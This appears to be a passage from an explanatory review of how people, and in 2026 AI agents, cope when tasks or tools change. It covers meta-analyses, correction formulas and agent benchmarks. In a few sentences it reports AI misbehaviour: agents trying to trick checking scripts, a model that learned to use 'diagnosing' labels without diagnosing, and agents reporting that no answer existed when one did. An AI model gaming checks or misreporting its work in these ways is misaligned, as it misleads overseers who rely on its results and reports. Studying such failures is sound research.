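| Howe, thesis; 181 people with learning or performance goals | First new pricing formula | No clear effect | Abler people gained more with a learning goal; almost no effect with a performance goal |
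| Howe, article; probably the same data | Two unexpected changes in a stock-market task | Ability mostly helped adaptation overall, except with performance goals | Included in the overall result |
| Walkowiak, thesis; small groups | Unannounced change in air traffic control | Not tested; ability barely related to performance before or after | Not tested |
| Jundt, thesis; 283 people | Greater difficulty, new information to use or new priorities | Not separated from relearning | Not separated from immediate loss |
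| Niessen and Lang; 66 and 105 people | Announced new landing rules | No ability measure reported | No ability measure reported |
| Graduate thesis on narrower abilities | Unexpected change of task | More flexible people made more errors | No clear effect of any ability |

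## Pooled results and evidence from real jobs

Most of the experiments on ability and task change had fewer than 300 participants, and their results conflict. A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, so chance affects it less. *How important is cognitive ability when adapting to changes?*, a 2020 meta-analysis by the psychologist Lukasz Stasielowicz, covers 133 correlations from 47 independent samples of people.

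Stasielowicz (2024), in *Focus on Opportunities and Adaptive Performance*, calls the average correlation between intelligence and adaptation "non-negligible" and adds that its strength depends on how researchers measured adaptation. More intelligent people therefore tend to score better on the measures researchers have used for adaptation, but the average doesn't show whether their performance also drops more when the task changes.

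### What went into the average

R Documentation's *Studies on the importance of cognitive ability in performance adaptation* describes the public version of the data, which has 23 columns of information about each correlation. They include the sample size, the kind of ability test, whether the participants were students or employees, and how complex the task was. Researchers can use this information to test for moderators, which are features of a study that make the correlation stronger or weaker.

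The columns also show that the studies measured adaptability in different ways. Some used a simulation or video game, like the experiments described so far. Others used a situational judgment test, in which people say what they would do about a hypothetical problem at work. In many of these tests, nothing changes during the test. In other studies, employees rated their own adaptability or someone else rated it.

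The measures of ability also differ. Stasielowicz sorted them into general tests, tests of specific abilities, and a third group of college admission scores and school grades. Grades depend on effort as well as ability, so a dutiful student may get good ones. LePine and colleagues found that dutifulness hurt performance after a rule change, so a study that used grades might underestimate the benefit of ability.

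Moderators are hard to separate when they are correlated. Researchers can easily bring students into a laboratory for three hours, but employers are more likely to let researchers hand out questionnaires. If most student samples played simulations and most employee samples were rated, a difference between students and employees could come from the difference between simulations and ratings. With only 47 samples, too few employees may have played simulations to tell.

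The 133 correlations are also not independent. Each sample supplied almost three on average, and correlations from the same people tend to be alike, because someone who is fast in a simulation is often accurate too. In the extreme case, if all the correlations from a sample were identical, treating them as independent would make the confidence interval about 40 percent too narrow.

Larger studies usually count for more in a meta-analysis, since chance affects them less. Suppose one study of 70 people finds a correlation of .40 and another of 700 people finds .10. The plain average is .25, but if the true correlation is the same everywhere, the best estimate is about .14. If the true correlation varies from task to task, as it probably does here, the small study deserves more weight than this estimate gives it, because it covers a task that the large one doesn't. If the true correlations have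 a standard deviation of .15 across tasks, the estimate rises to about .23. That figure is an average across tasks, and the correlation for any one of them could be quite different.

### One experiment, two opposite correlations

None of the 23 columns shows whether a correlation concerns the level of performance after the change, the immediate loss or the speed of relearning. This matters because ability can look helpful on one measure and harmful on another, as with Ana and Ben.

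If r₁ and r₂ are the correlations between ability and performance before and after a change, and s₁ and s₂ are the spreads of people's scores, then the correlation between ability and the change in people's scores is

(r₂·s₂ − r₁·s₁) / s_d

where s_d is the spread of the changes themselves. The correlation with the post-change level is just r₂. It can be positive while the whole expression is negative, and this happens whenever r₂·s₂ is positive but smaller than r₁·s₁.

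In the tank game, ability correlated .31 with scores just before the new map and .26 just after, while the spread fell from 21.9 to 14.1 points. If scores on the two trials correlate .6, the spread of the changes is about 17.5, and the formula gives

(.26 × 14.1 − .31 × 21.9) / 17.5 = −.18

A meta-analyst could enter this experiment as +.26, based on performance after the task changed, or as −.18, based on how much scores changed. Averaging the two gives .04, and the analyst might conclude that ability hardly matters, when the average is near zero only because the two results have opposite signs.

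Performance after the change is the easiest result to pool, because a researcher only needs to correlate it with scores on an ability test. The growth model estimates loss in the task's own units, such as points in a tank battle or dollars of error in a stock price, so a researcher has to convert those estimates before averaging them with correlations. Stasielowicz points out that an average score after a change doesn't capture the process of adapting, and recommends modeling each person's performance over time.

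A positive pooled correlation can therefore help an employer predict who will do better work under the new rules, but not whose work will need checking right after the rules change.

### Ratings and task scores

A task score measures how someone performed on one task after one kind of change, while a questionnaire can cover many kinds, including ones that are hard to stage in a laboratory, such as a new group of colleagues or clients from another country. Ability may not help equally with all of these, so questionnaire ratings might be less strongly related to ability than task scores are, even if both are accurate.

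People's ratings of themselves may not be accurate, though. In the 2024 study, Stasielowicz measured how many opportunities 258 people saw in their working future. The same people rated their own adaptability and did a stock-pricing task that changed partway through. After adjusting for education, Stasielowicz found that people who saw more opportunities rated themselves as more adaptable, but found no substantial evidence that they coped better when the task changed.

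An earlier meta-analysis by Stasielowicz found the same pattern for goal orientation. People who were keen to learn or to show good performance described themselves as more adaptable, but neither motive was substantially related to objective scores. In both cases, the predictor and the adaptability rating were self-reported. Someone with a generally favorable view of themselves will score high on both, which produces a correlation even if they adapt no better than anyone else.

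Ability tests have right and wrong answers, so a favorable self-image can't raise the score in the same way. But in both ability tests and the simulations, people solve unfamiliar problems, often under time pressure, and some people are good at that. This similarity may explain part of any correlation between ability and simulation scores, and that part might not carry over to a claims office where new rules arrive between phone calls.

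Supervisors' ratings avoid self-flattery, but they probably don't measure the immediate loss either. A supervisor who rates a clerk's adaptability in December is remembering months of work, so the rating is closest to the post-change level. Ana will probably look more adaptable than Ben, even though her performance dropped more on the day of the change.

### What predicted adaptability in 739 military personnel

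*Predicting Adaptive Performance* is one of the larger tests of these questions in real jobs. Pulakos and colleagues had supervisors rate the adaptive performance of 739 military personnel, who also took tests of cognitive ability and personality. The researchers wrote three new questionnaires based on their eight dimensions of adaptability. They covered people's past experience of situations that called for each kind of adapting, their interest in such situations, and their confidence that they could handle them (self-efficacy).

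Pulakos and colleagues found that ability, personality and the new questionnaires all predicted the supervisors' ratings. Some of the questions about past experience also improved on predictions made from ability and personality alone. This is evidence that experience provides information that an ability test doesn't. It doesn't show how much ability would add to a prediction based on experience, which could be a different amount.

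Suppose ability correlates .20 with a supervisor's rating, experience correlates .25 with it, and ability and experience correlate .30 with each other. The best combination of the two then correlates about .28 with the rating. Adding experience to an ability test raises the correlation by about .08, while adding an ability test to experience raises it by only about .03. An employer deciding whether to pay for an ability test needs to know how much it adds to the information already on the application form.

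Past experience may also be partly a result of being adaptable. Officers are likely to send people who cope well to places where things keep changing, so those people get more experience of change. If so, giving someone else the same experience might not make them equally adaptable.

The study was concurrent, meaning the researchers measured the predictors and performance at about the same time, in people who already had the job. In a predictive study, an employer tests applicants and then waits to see how they perform. A concurrent study is quicker, but it leaves out people who failed the entrance test or left because they couldn't cope. The 739 people also didn't all go through the same change, so the ratings can't show how anyone's performance shifted when a particular change happened.

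Stephanie Murphy (2015), not the Kevin Murphy who wrote about transition stages, surveyed 313 employees across the United States for a doctoral dissertation. People who scored higher on adaptability also scored better on doing their tasks and on helping beyond their duties, and adaptability scores also predicted harmful behavior at work. But the dissertation defined adaptability to include cognitive qualities, so this doesn't isolate the effect of ability, and all the data came from surveys.

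Stephanie Murphy had also hoped that an adaptability measure would be fairer than an ability test, meaning that its scores would predict performance more evenly across different groups of people. The results did not support this. An employer who wants to replace ability tests with adaptability questionnaires for the sake of fairness would need better evidence than this survey provides.

### Is the correlation higher than for ordinary work?

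If ability matters more when work changes, as Kevin Murphy's theory predicts, it should correlate more strongly with adaptive performance than with performance in general. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* provides a natural baseline, an average correlation of .16 across 153 samples. But estimates for ordinary job performance vary widely, depending on which data researchers used and how they corrected them.

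| Estimate for overall job performance | Uncorrected correlation | Corrected correlation | Chance that the higher scorer of two people performs better, from the corrected figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter (1998), twentieth-century data | Not given | .51 | 67 percent |
| 2022 reanalysis of twentieth-century data | .24 | .31 | 60 percent |
| Studies from this century | .16 | .22 | 57 percent |

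The uncorrected figure of .24, from *Exploring the Relationship between Cognitive Ability Tilt and Job Performance*, fits the older research fairly well. *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age* reports that hundreds of studies up to the 1960s found correlations of .20 to .30. Later researchers roughly doubled these to about .50 by correcting the same data. About two-thirds of the fall from .51 to .22 comes from the reanalysis of twentieth-century research, and one-third comes from newer data.

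One of the corrections is for unreliable ratings. Two supervisors who rate the same clerk often disagree, and this random disagreement lowers the correlation between ratings and anything else. To estimate what the correlation would be with perfect ratings, researchers divide it by the square root of the ratings' reliability. If two supervisors' ratings correlate .6, a correlation of .16 becomes

.16 / √.6 = .21

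Scores in a simulation are also unreliable, but for a different reason. The computer counts without error, but a player can have a lucky round, and luck affects a score from a single trial right after a change more than it affects an average of several trials. A corrected correlation for supervisors' ratings and an uncorrected one for game scores therefore differ in the source of the error and in whether it has been corrected for, apart from any difference in the role of ability.

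The other main correction is for range restriction. Employers don't hire everyone who applies, and if they choose people partly by ability, those they hire are more alike in ability than the applicants were. Among people who are nearly alike, a test can't predict much. If k is the spread of ability among the people hired, as a fraction of the spread among applicants, a correlation of r among applicants becomes

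k·r / √(1 − r² + k²·r²)

among the people hired. If an employer takes only applicants with above-average scores, k is about .6, and a correlation of .30 falls to .19. The test was just as useful for choosing among the applicants, but a researcher who studied only the employees would think it was much weaker.

Researchers disagree about how often to make this correction. Paul Sackett and colleagues, whose reanalysis produced the figure of .31, argue that range restriction is a serious problem mainly when the employer used the test, or one like it, to choose the people in the study. They think this almost never happened in the concurrent studies of ability. Their opponents reply that ability tests are among the most popular hiring tools, so many of the workers in those studies had probably passed one. If the opponents are right, the average of .22 for this century is too low, because it includes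 the correction only for predictive studies.

Range restriction also affects studies of adaptation, since colleges and armed forces both select people partly by test scores. It can hide harm as well as benefit, so an unselected group might show a larger benefit of ability or a larger immediate loss for more able people.

The correlation also varies widely between jobs and studies, even for ordinary performance. The average of .16 is fairly precise, with a rough confidence interval of .14 to .18. But after the researchers allowed for chance, the studies' correlations still had a standard deviation of .09. If they follow a bell curve, about four-fifths lie between .04 and .28. The corrected correlations have an average of .22 and a standard deviation of .11, so the same share would lie between .08 and .36.

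A correlation of .25 between ability and adaptation would therefore be within the normal range for studies of ordinary work. A better test of whether ability matters more when work changes would have the same supervisors rate the same people on both routine and adaptive performance. Selection and unreliable ratings would then affect ability's correlations with both in similar ways.

Even then, they would need a large sample. Suppose ability correlates .16 with ratings of routine work and .20 with ratings of adaptive work, and the two sets of ratings correlate .7. A study of 739 people would usually miss this difference, and an 80 percent chance of detecting it would require about 3,000 people. The task-change experiments used much smaller groups, so they could detect only large differences of this kind.

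### Real changes in tools and procedures

The most direct evidence would come from a workplace that tested its staff's ability, changed their tools or procedures, and recorded their work before and after the change. Neither the military study nor Stephanie Murphy's survey did this. According to a US Army Research Institute report on junior officers, there was very little published research on adaptive performance in military settings, let alone on who copes with a particular change.

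Researchers have followed employees through real reorganizations, but often to study factors other than intelligence. In one study, employees who received more information about a coming change, such as whether they would have new colleagues or need training, reported performing better afterwards. They rated their own performance, so a favorable view of the employer might explain part of this result.

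Companies usually announce big changes, whereas most task-change experiments conceal them. Stasielowicz (2024), in *The importance of change communication and state motivation when adapting to changes*, tested how much an announcement helps. Stasielowicz asked 300 people to imagine they were training as bank employees. One group heard nothing about a change. A second group learned at the start that the requirements might change. A third group got the same early hint and also learned, right after the change, which two cues had changed in importance.

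People who got both hints had a smaller drop in performance when the task changed, and they kept most of this advantage to the end. The early warning alone made no substantial difference. A general notice that "procedures may change this year" may therefore do little for the clerks, but telling them on the day which rules have changed could prevent many of their mistakes.

Announcing a change could also alter the effect of ability. If abler people do well after a change because they are good at working out what is different, an announcement should reduce their lead. But if they lose more because they are slow to suspect a change, it should help them most. The experiment was about hints and motivation, not ability, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. A researcher could test both by repeating the experiment with an ability test at the start.

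An insurance company that tests clerks when it hires them and then introduces new claims software one branch at a time would already have most of the data for a field study. Branches still using the old software would provide the comparison group that the tank game lacked. Researchers could estimate how many more mistakes higher-scoring clerks made in the first week and how far ahead they were after three months. If the company announced the change in only some branches, researchers could also learn whether the warning helped higher-scoring clerks more than the rest.

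## 2026: AI agents tested in environments that have been altered

Researchers can test how an AI agent copes with a change much faster than they could test people. An insurance company, for example, would need months to find out how its clerks cope with new claims software. An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by choosing one action after another. Researchers copy the computer system the agent works on, change one thing in the copy, and give the agent the same task in both versions. Each run starts afresh, so the agent doesn't improve with practice between runs. Its results on the original version show how well it does without the change, which most experiments on people could only estimate.

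In most of these tests, the change is already in place when the agent starts. The agent hasn't recently practiced the original version, so any habits that get in its way come from its training. Only some experiments change anything while the agent is working.

### Breaking one assumption

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested agents that work in a terminal, a text window where they type commands and read the output. Each task consists of an instruction, a computer environment and scripts that check the result. The agent might have to count the errors in log files or get a web server running.

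A successful run usually depends on conditions that the instruction doesn't mention. For example, an agent may save its results in a folder called /workspace, which works only because it has permission to write there. If the researchers make the folder read-only, the same commands fail, even though the instruction and the checks haven't changed. An agent that adapts can restore its write permission and finish the task.

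Singh and colleagues built an automated pipeline called AGNI to make hundreds of such changes. The language model GPT-5.5 carries out nearly every step. It first attempts the original task eight times, and the pipeline keeps the task only if at least one attempt succeeds. GPT-5.5 then reads the attempts and lists the assumptions behind them, such as which files exist, which commands work and what the agent has permission to do. It proposes changes that would each break one assumption. For the promising changes, it builds the altered environment and writes a new solution.

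Each altered task then has to pass several checks. The new solution must work in the altered environment and the old one must fail, which shows that the task is still solvable and that the change matters. GPT-5.5 must also solve the altered task at least once in eight fresh attempts. GPT-5.5 then reads those attempts step by step and rejects the task if the model didn't need to adapt in a successful attempt, or if it tried to trick the checking scripts in any attempt.

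Singh and colleagues selected 345 pairs of original and altered tasks for testing: 140 from the Endless Terminals collection, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. GPT-5.5 rated how plausible each change was on a five-point scale and gave 72 percent a 4 or 5, meaning that something like it happens in real systems.

Some of the changes produce an error message, while others let a command run normally but return a wrong answer. In one altered task, the log files use a different text encoding, so an ordinary search for the word "ERROR" finds nothing. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini treated the count of zero as suspicious, looked at the raw data, and decoded the files before counting again. In another, GPT-5.5, usually the stronger model, also treated the zeros as suspicious but repeated the same kind of search and reported the zeros.

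### The adaptation gap

Singh and colleagues measured each agent's success rate in three conditions: on the original task, on the altered task, and on the altered task with a sentence in the instruction that reveals the change but not how to deal with it. From these they calculated three figures:

adaptation gap = original success − altered success

disclosure gain = success when told − altered success

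recovery fraction = disclosure gain / adaptation gap

Suppose an agent succeeds in 80 percent of attempts when the folder is writable and 50 percent when it is read-only, so its adaptation gap is 30 points. If telling the agent in the instruction that the folder is read-only raises its success rate to 70 percent, the disclosure gain is 20 points and the recovery fraction is two-thirds.

Besides adaptation, the gap reflects the extra work an altered task usually takes, which gives even an agent that understands the change immediately more chances to make a mistake. An agent that has been told about the folder still has to do this work, but doesn't have to find out why its commands fail. In the example, about 20 of the 30 points come from not knowing about the change, and the other 10 from the extra work.

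### Did stronger models lose more?

Seven models attempted every original and altered task five times. The table gives their success rates in percent and the gaps in points. (Some gaps differ by 0.1 from the other figures because of rounding.)

| Model | Endless Terminals: original | Gap | Altered | TB-Lite: original | Gap | Altered | Terminal-Bench 2: original | Gap | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
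| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 22.5 | 74.5 | 93.2 | 21.5 | 71.7 | 88.8 | 9.1 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 32.6 | 61.9 | 65.0 | 25.5 | 39.5 | 75.9 | 29.3 | 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 18.0 | 74.7 | 83.6 | 25.3 | 58.3 | 73.8 | 12.4 | 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 15.1 | 74.2 | 70.2 | 20.8 | 49.3 | 66.0 | 12.0 | 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 49.2 | 29.4 | 52.7 | 35.1 | 17.6 | 28.0 | 14.7 | 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 36.4 | 35.5 | 48.3 | 31.7 | 16.6 | 40.0 | 23.4 | 16.6 |
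| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 | 40.9 | 23.6 | 32.4 | 22.1 | 10.3 | 21.1 | 14.3 | 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 | 30.7 | 53.4 | 63.6 | 26.0 | 37.6 | 56.2 | 16.5 | 39.8 |

Every model did worse on the altered tasks in all three sets. Singh and colleagues emphasize that a good score on the original tasks does not reliably predict adaptation. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher than Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks (94.5 percent to 92.7) but much lower on the altered ones (61.9 percent to 74.7). On Terminal-Bench 2, GPT-5.4-mini was 2 points ahead on the original tasks and 15 points behind on the altered ones.

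A lead of 2 points means little with so few tasks, so these two models were about equally good before the change. They are a useful comparison because they coped very differently with the change, and nobody could have predicted that from their scores on the original tasks.

Across all seven models, though, a model's score on the original tasks predicts its score on the altered ones very well. The correlation is about .92 on Endless Terminals, .98 on TB-Lite and .97 on Terminal-Bench 2. Comparing every pair of models within each task set gives 63 comparisons, and in 57 of them the model that did better on the original tasks also did better on the altered ones. Most of the six exceptions involve GPT-5.4-mini.

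If anything, stronger models lost less. The correlation between the original score and the gap is about −.69 on Endless Terminals, −.36 on TB-Lite and −.08 on Terminal-Bench 2. The difference is large in proportion to the models' original success. GPT-5.5 lost 10 to 23 percent of its original success rate, depending on the task set, while Mistral-Large-3 lost 63 to 68 percent.

On Endless Terminals, a model that led another by 10 points on the original tasks led by about 17 points, on average, on the altered ones. On the other two sets, the lead stayed at 10 or 11 points. In the tank game, by contrast, the change shrank the more able players' lead.

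Part of the widening on Endless Terminals is probably a ceiling effect. Three models had already solved more than 90 percent of the original tasks, which limited how far their scores could exceed the others'. The altered tasks were harder and eased that limit. On Terminal-Bench 2, the weakest models' scores were already low. Mistral-Large-3 started at only 21.1 percent, so its score had little room to fall.

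With only seven models, even the strongest of the three correlations with the gap, −.69, could reflect a true value anywhere from about −.95 to .13. The same seven models attempted all three task sets, so the sets don't provide independent confirmation. The models also ran with different settings. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini reasoned at length before each action, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Grok-4.20 did not.

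GPT-5.5's results need particular caution because it built and screened the altered tasks. The test left out tasks it could never solve, which limited how much it could lose. Without GPT-5.5, the correlations between original and altered success are still at least .90, but the correlations between original success and the gap become about −.65, −.18 and .22. The data therefore give no good reason to think that stronger models lose more, but they are too limited to show that stronger models lose less.

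Task selection may also have made GPT-5.4-mini's gap look larger than it really is. Singh and colleagues used that model to help estimate how much harder each change made a task, and then chose tasks from across the range. If they chose an unusual number of tasks that GPT-5.4-mini handled badly, the selection would explain part of the contrast with Kimi-2.6.

### Recognizing, diagnosing and revising

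In each task set, every model used the file, command or setting that the researchers had changed in at least 90 percent of its runs on altered tasks. To find out where the agents went wrong after encountering the change, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label every step of the runs on Endless Terminals. It recorded whether the agent had recognized that something was unexpected, diagnosed the cause, and successfully revised its method to get around the problem. These are close to Jundt's three steps of adaptation.

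GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognized that something was wrong about equally often, in 80.6 and 80.0 percent of runs. But GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5 percent of its runs and revised its method in 77.5 percent, compared with 55.3 and 47.1 percent for Grok-4.20. Grok-4.20 repeated a failed approach at least once in 41 percent of its runs, compared with 10 percent for GPT-5.5. The weaker adapters also tended to stop sooner. They averaged less than one extra turn on altered tasks, while GPT-5.5, Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged between 1.4 and 2.2.

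Agents that changed their method without finding the cause usually did worse. Grok-4.20 completed the task 64 percent of the time when it revised its method after a diagnosis, compared with 20 percent when it revised without one. The difference was smaller for GPT-5.5, at 96 and 68 percent. Some of the difference may reflect the tasks, since a change that is easy to diagnose is probably also easier to get around. GPT-5.5 also judged all the runs, including its own.

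More reasoning helped some models. Raising GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its success rate on altered tasks from 41.5 to 61.9 percent and reduced its gap from 44.0 to 32.6 points. GPT-OSS-120B also improved, from 22.2 to 35.3 percent, but its gap shrank by only 4 points. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort and slightly worse at high effort. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the smallest gap on Endless Terminals with reasoning switched off, so extended reasoning isn't always necessary.

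Telling the agents about the change closed 71.7 percent of the gap on average, and between 59.2 and 82.1 percent for individual models. In most cases, the agents could do the altered task but failed because they didn't work out what had changed. Stasielowicz's imaginary bank trainees also lost less when they learned exactly which cues had changed. A company that knows its software is about to change can take the easy precaution of adding a sentence to the agent's instructions, though this won't help with changes it doesn't know about.

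Agents can also fail to use helpful information they have seen. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete task solutions where agents were likely to find them. On one set of terminal tasks, agents saw the solution in 79 to 81 percent of runs but opened or used it in only 37 to 50 percent. The gap was widest on AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks such as managing email and calendars. In 97.5 percent of its runs there, the model gpt-oss-120b read that a certain command returned the full solution, but it used the command in only 0.5 percent.

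Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents lack curiosity about their environment. But ignoring a file labeled as the solution isn't necessarily a failure. An employee who found the answers to a test lying on a desk might leave them alone out of honesty or because they suspected a trick. A read-only folder is a better test in this respect, because there is no good reason to ignore it.

Still, some of the variation is hard to explain by honesty. With more reasoning, gpt-oss-120b used the terminal solutions it had seen 46 percent of the time, up from 18 percent. On a set of programming tasks, giving agents a special tool for editing files made them more successful overall but less likely to use a solution they had found. Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents with such a tool tend to start editing before they look around. A familiar tool might therefore speed up an agent's work in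 an unchanged environment but delay it in noticing a change.

### Changes that agents meet during a run

An agent that finds a broken tool halfway through a task is closer to the clerk whose rules change at midday. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 327 retail tasks, such as checking the status of a refund. The agents had to search a library of 1,665 tools for the ones they needed, and each task required at least five.

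In some versions of the test, the researchers replaced useful tools with faulty ones. They chose the replacements before the run, but the agent discovered them only as it worked. At least one route to completing the task always remained. GPT-5.4 completed 51.9 percent of tasks when no route was blocked, about 30 percent when only one route remained, and 11.4 percent when that route was the longest.

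The last figure exaggerates how badly GPT-5.4 adapted, because longer routes were harder even when nothing was blocked. To separate poor adaptation from the difficulty of a long route, researchers would need to know how often the model completes the same route when it is the only one from the start and every tool it finds works. Liu and colleagues also note that the longest route hurt stronger models more. But Llama-3.3-70B completed only 19 percent of the tasks when nothing was blocked, so it could lose at most 19 percentage points, fewer than GPT-5.4 lost.

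The kind of fault also mattered. Some tools returned an error message, some did a different job from the one the agent needed, and others silently returned nonsense, such as a refund status of "tuna". Silent faults did the most damage. Agents never passed an error message to another tool as if it were data, but after a silent fault they used the false value in a later step 42 percent of the time. Like the clerks before the supervisor starts sending back files, they then kept working because nothing had alerted them to the mistake.

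When an agent was about to stop with a wrong answer, the researchers told it to keep exploring, up to five times, but most models improved by less than 5 points. At 71 percent of the wrong steps in failed blocked runs, the agent had already found a tool that would have moved it forward. GPT-5.4 usually ended its failed runs by reporting that it couldn't find the answer, although it had been told in its instructions that there was one.

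In *CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025), an agent planned part of a trip, such as where to stay, using tools that each had a price. It had to find the cheapest sequence of tools that would do the job. Partway through, the researchers changed the prices, banned a tool, removed some tools that combined several steps, or changed what the traveler wanted. This is the closest of these designs to a task-change experiment, although the agent didn't have several practice trials before the change.

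On five-step tasks without changes, GPT-5 found the cheapest sequence 95.5 percent of the time and Gemini-2.5-Pro 83.7 percent. When prices changed, GPT-5's success rate fell by around 20 percentage points and Gemini-2.5-Pro's by almost 40. On the hardest tasks, GPT-5 succeeded 74.8 percent of the time without changes and 34.9 percent in the hardest setting with price changes. Repeated changes lowered success rates further. On seven-step tasks, Gemini-2.5-Pro fell from about 45 percent to about 10 percent after three price changes.

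Banning a tool lowered both models' scores less than changing prices did, by only about 5 to 10 points, even though it usually required a bigger change of plan. On a scale where 0 means that the cheapest sequence stayed the same and 1 means that it changed completely, the value was .54 for a banned tool and .38 for new prices. The likely reason is that agents received a message about the ban but had to notice the new prices themselves.

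These figures may understate how well the agents would serve a customer. An agent that planned the right trip at a slightly higher cost than necessary counted as a failure, and most models completed the tasks about 90 percent of the time when nothing changed. GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro are also from 2025, so newer agents may cope better.

In both experiments, the scores cover the whole run, so they can't show whether an agent made several mistakes right after the change and then recovered, or never recovered. Researchers could distinguish these cases by giving an agent a long series of similar jobs, changing a rule in the middle and scoring each job. They could then apply Lang and Bliese's growth model to the scores.

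### Training on altered tasks

Singh and colleagues tested whether agents cope better with change if they meet more of it in training. They used Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model than the seven in their main comparison, and trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and gets a reward for success. One version trained on 8,000 ordinary tasks, while others trained on 4,000 ordinary and 4,000 altered ones. The table shows their success on new tasks from Endless Terminals.

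| Training | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Gap | Share of original success lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 7.1 | 29.2 | 80% |
| Ordinary tasks only | 56.9 | 11.1 | 45.8 | 80% |
| Ordinary tasks plus altered versions of other tasks | 56.2 | 27.6 | 28.6 | 51% |
| The same tasks in both versions | 59.8 | 29.5 | 30.4 | 51% |
| The same tasks in both versions, stating the purpose of each action | 64.3 | 37.9 | 26.4 | 41% |

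Ordinary training made the model much better at ordinary tasks and increased its gap by 17 points. As in the tank game, the more capable model lost more, but it lost the same share of its original success, 80 percent, before and after training. The gap grew because the trained model's original success was higher, and there's no sign that training made it less flexible.

Replacing half of the ordinary training tasks with altered ones more than doubled success on new altered tasks, from 11.1 to at least 27.6 percent, with almost no loss of success on ordinary ones. The last version in the table, which also had to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying, did better still. The improvement might not extend to very different changes, because the same pipeline produced the altered tasks for training and testing. On altered TB-Lite tasks, success rose only from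 2.7 percent to 4.1 or 5.0 percent.

The training method also mattered. Singh and colleagues trained another copy of the model on ordinary tasks using ECHO, a method that also trains it to predict the terminal's next output. This copy solved 26.3 percent of the altered tasks, nearly as many as the copies that had trained on alterations. Learning to predict a command's output may help a model detect when the result is wrong, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

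Rewarding the model for appearing to adapt worked badly. In one version, it earned a bonus for trying new fixes after it had labeled an action as diagnosing or revising. With this bonus, it used one of those labels after 88 percent of its failures, up from 32 percent, but its success on altered tasks fell from 37.9 to 25.1 percent. Diagnosing was correlated with success in the earlier comparison of models, but a model can learn to use the label without finding the cause of a failure.

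Training can also teach a model to ignore what its tools return. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to look up places and do calculations with a set of tools. One version learned by copying examples of successful runs and another by reinforcement learning. Both became very good at the original tasks. The researchers then changed the tools, their descriptions or the rules for using them.

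The version trained to copy examples often relied on tools' names instead of their descriptions. It would use a familiar tool even when this was no longer allowed under the tool's new description, and when a message redirected it to a replacement tool, it often continued as if the first tool had worked. The reinforcement-learning version handled both changes better. But when the researchers reversed the required order of two tools, both versions tended to keep to the old order.

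On the hardest tests, the original model, before any of this training, lost 29.8 points when descriptions forbade a familiar tool and 8.5 points when a message redirected it. After long training on successful examples, it lost 50.4 and 45.3 points. As in Singh and colleagues' experiment, the trained model had more points to lose. But its mistakes, a kind of evidence missing from the tank game, suggest that habit played a part, because the model ignored clear written instructions in favor of what had worked during training.

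Lv and colleagues then replaced 30 percent of the training examples with disturbed ones, in which a tool had a new name, returned an unexpected message or failed completely. The two losses shrank to 4.1 and 5.3 points. The model also learned to stop in 99.6 percent of cases where a task had become impossible, up from 0.2 percent.

Training on one kind of disturbance mostly helped the model with similar changes. Training only on unexpected messages cut the loss from a redirection to 3.2 points, but the model still lost 30.1 points when a description ruled out a familiar tool, and it almost never stopped when a task was impossible. Training only on complete failures taught it to stop and did little else. Snow and colleagues' Air Force recruits showed a similar pattern. A model that copes well with one kind of change may have learned to handle that kind without learning to adapt in general.

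The breadth of ordinary training may also affect how well agents adapt. Engländer and colleagues trained one model on AppWorld tasks alone and another on a wider range of terminal tasks. On the first attempt, the specialist solved 44.2 percent of AppWorld tasks and the generalist 34.5 percent. With ten attempts at each task, the specialist solved 65.8 percent and the generalist 69.0 percent. The specialist seems to have learned one good method for each kind of task, while the generalist had more alternatives to try. Nothing in these tasks had stopped working, so the results don't show whether the generalist's success rate would fall less if something did.

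Another option is to retrain an agent after the change. Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*, studied agents that look at a screen, click and type. They changed the LibreOffice version, the operating system and the screen resolution, all of which change in real offices. The agents' success fell by up to 51 percent of its original level.

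Xue and colleagues then let the agents practice in the changed environment. Each agent explored the software, another model wrote practice tasks based on what the agent found, and a third model judged the results. After each round, the tasks became harder where the agent was doing well and easier where it was struggling. The agents had completed only 6.5 and 15.3 percent of the spreadsheet tasks in the original environment, so the increase in success of up to 145 percent after three rounds is less impressive than it sounds. In separate tests, practicing with one program didn't generally make the agents worse at others.

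The agent does this kind of practice after the environment changes and before it returns to work, so someone has to know about the change. The practice also requires a copy of the new system where mistakes do no harm. A company that updates its own software can meet both requirements. But if an outside supplier changes a website overnight, the agent will be working with the new version before anyone can retrain it.

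## What the human findings can and cannot say about AI systems

A company choosing an AI agent can look up its capability score, a single figure that summarizes a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). Abler people usually perform better after a task changes. It is tempting to infer that the AI system with the highest capability score will cope best when its rules or tools change. The inference rests on four premises:

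- Capability scores measure something in AI models that resembles GMA in people.
- The scores predict results outside the benchmarks that went into them.
- Patterns across existing models hold for other models, as patterns in a sample of people hold for other people.
- Whatever makes abler people adapt well or badly also operates in AI systems.

Even if all four hold, the company still has to decide whether "coping best" means performing best after the change or losing least.

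### Does a capability score resemble GMA?

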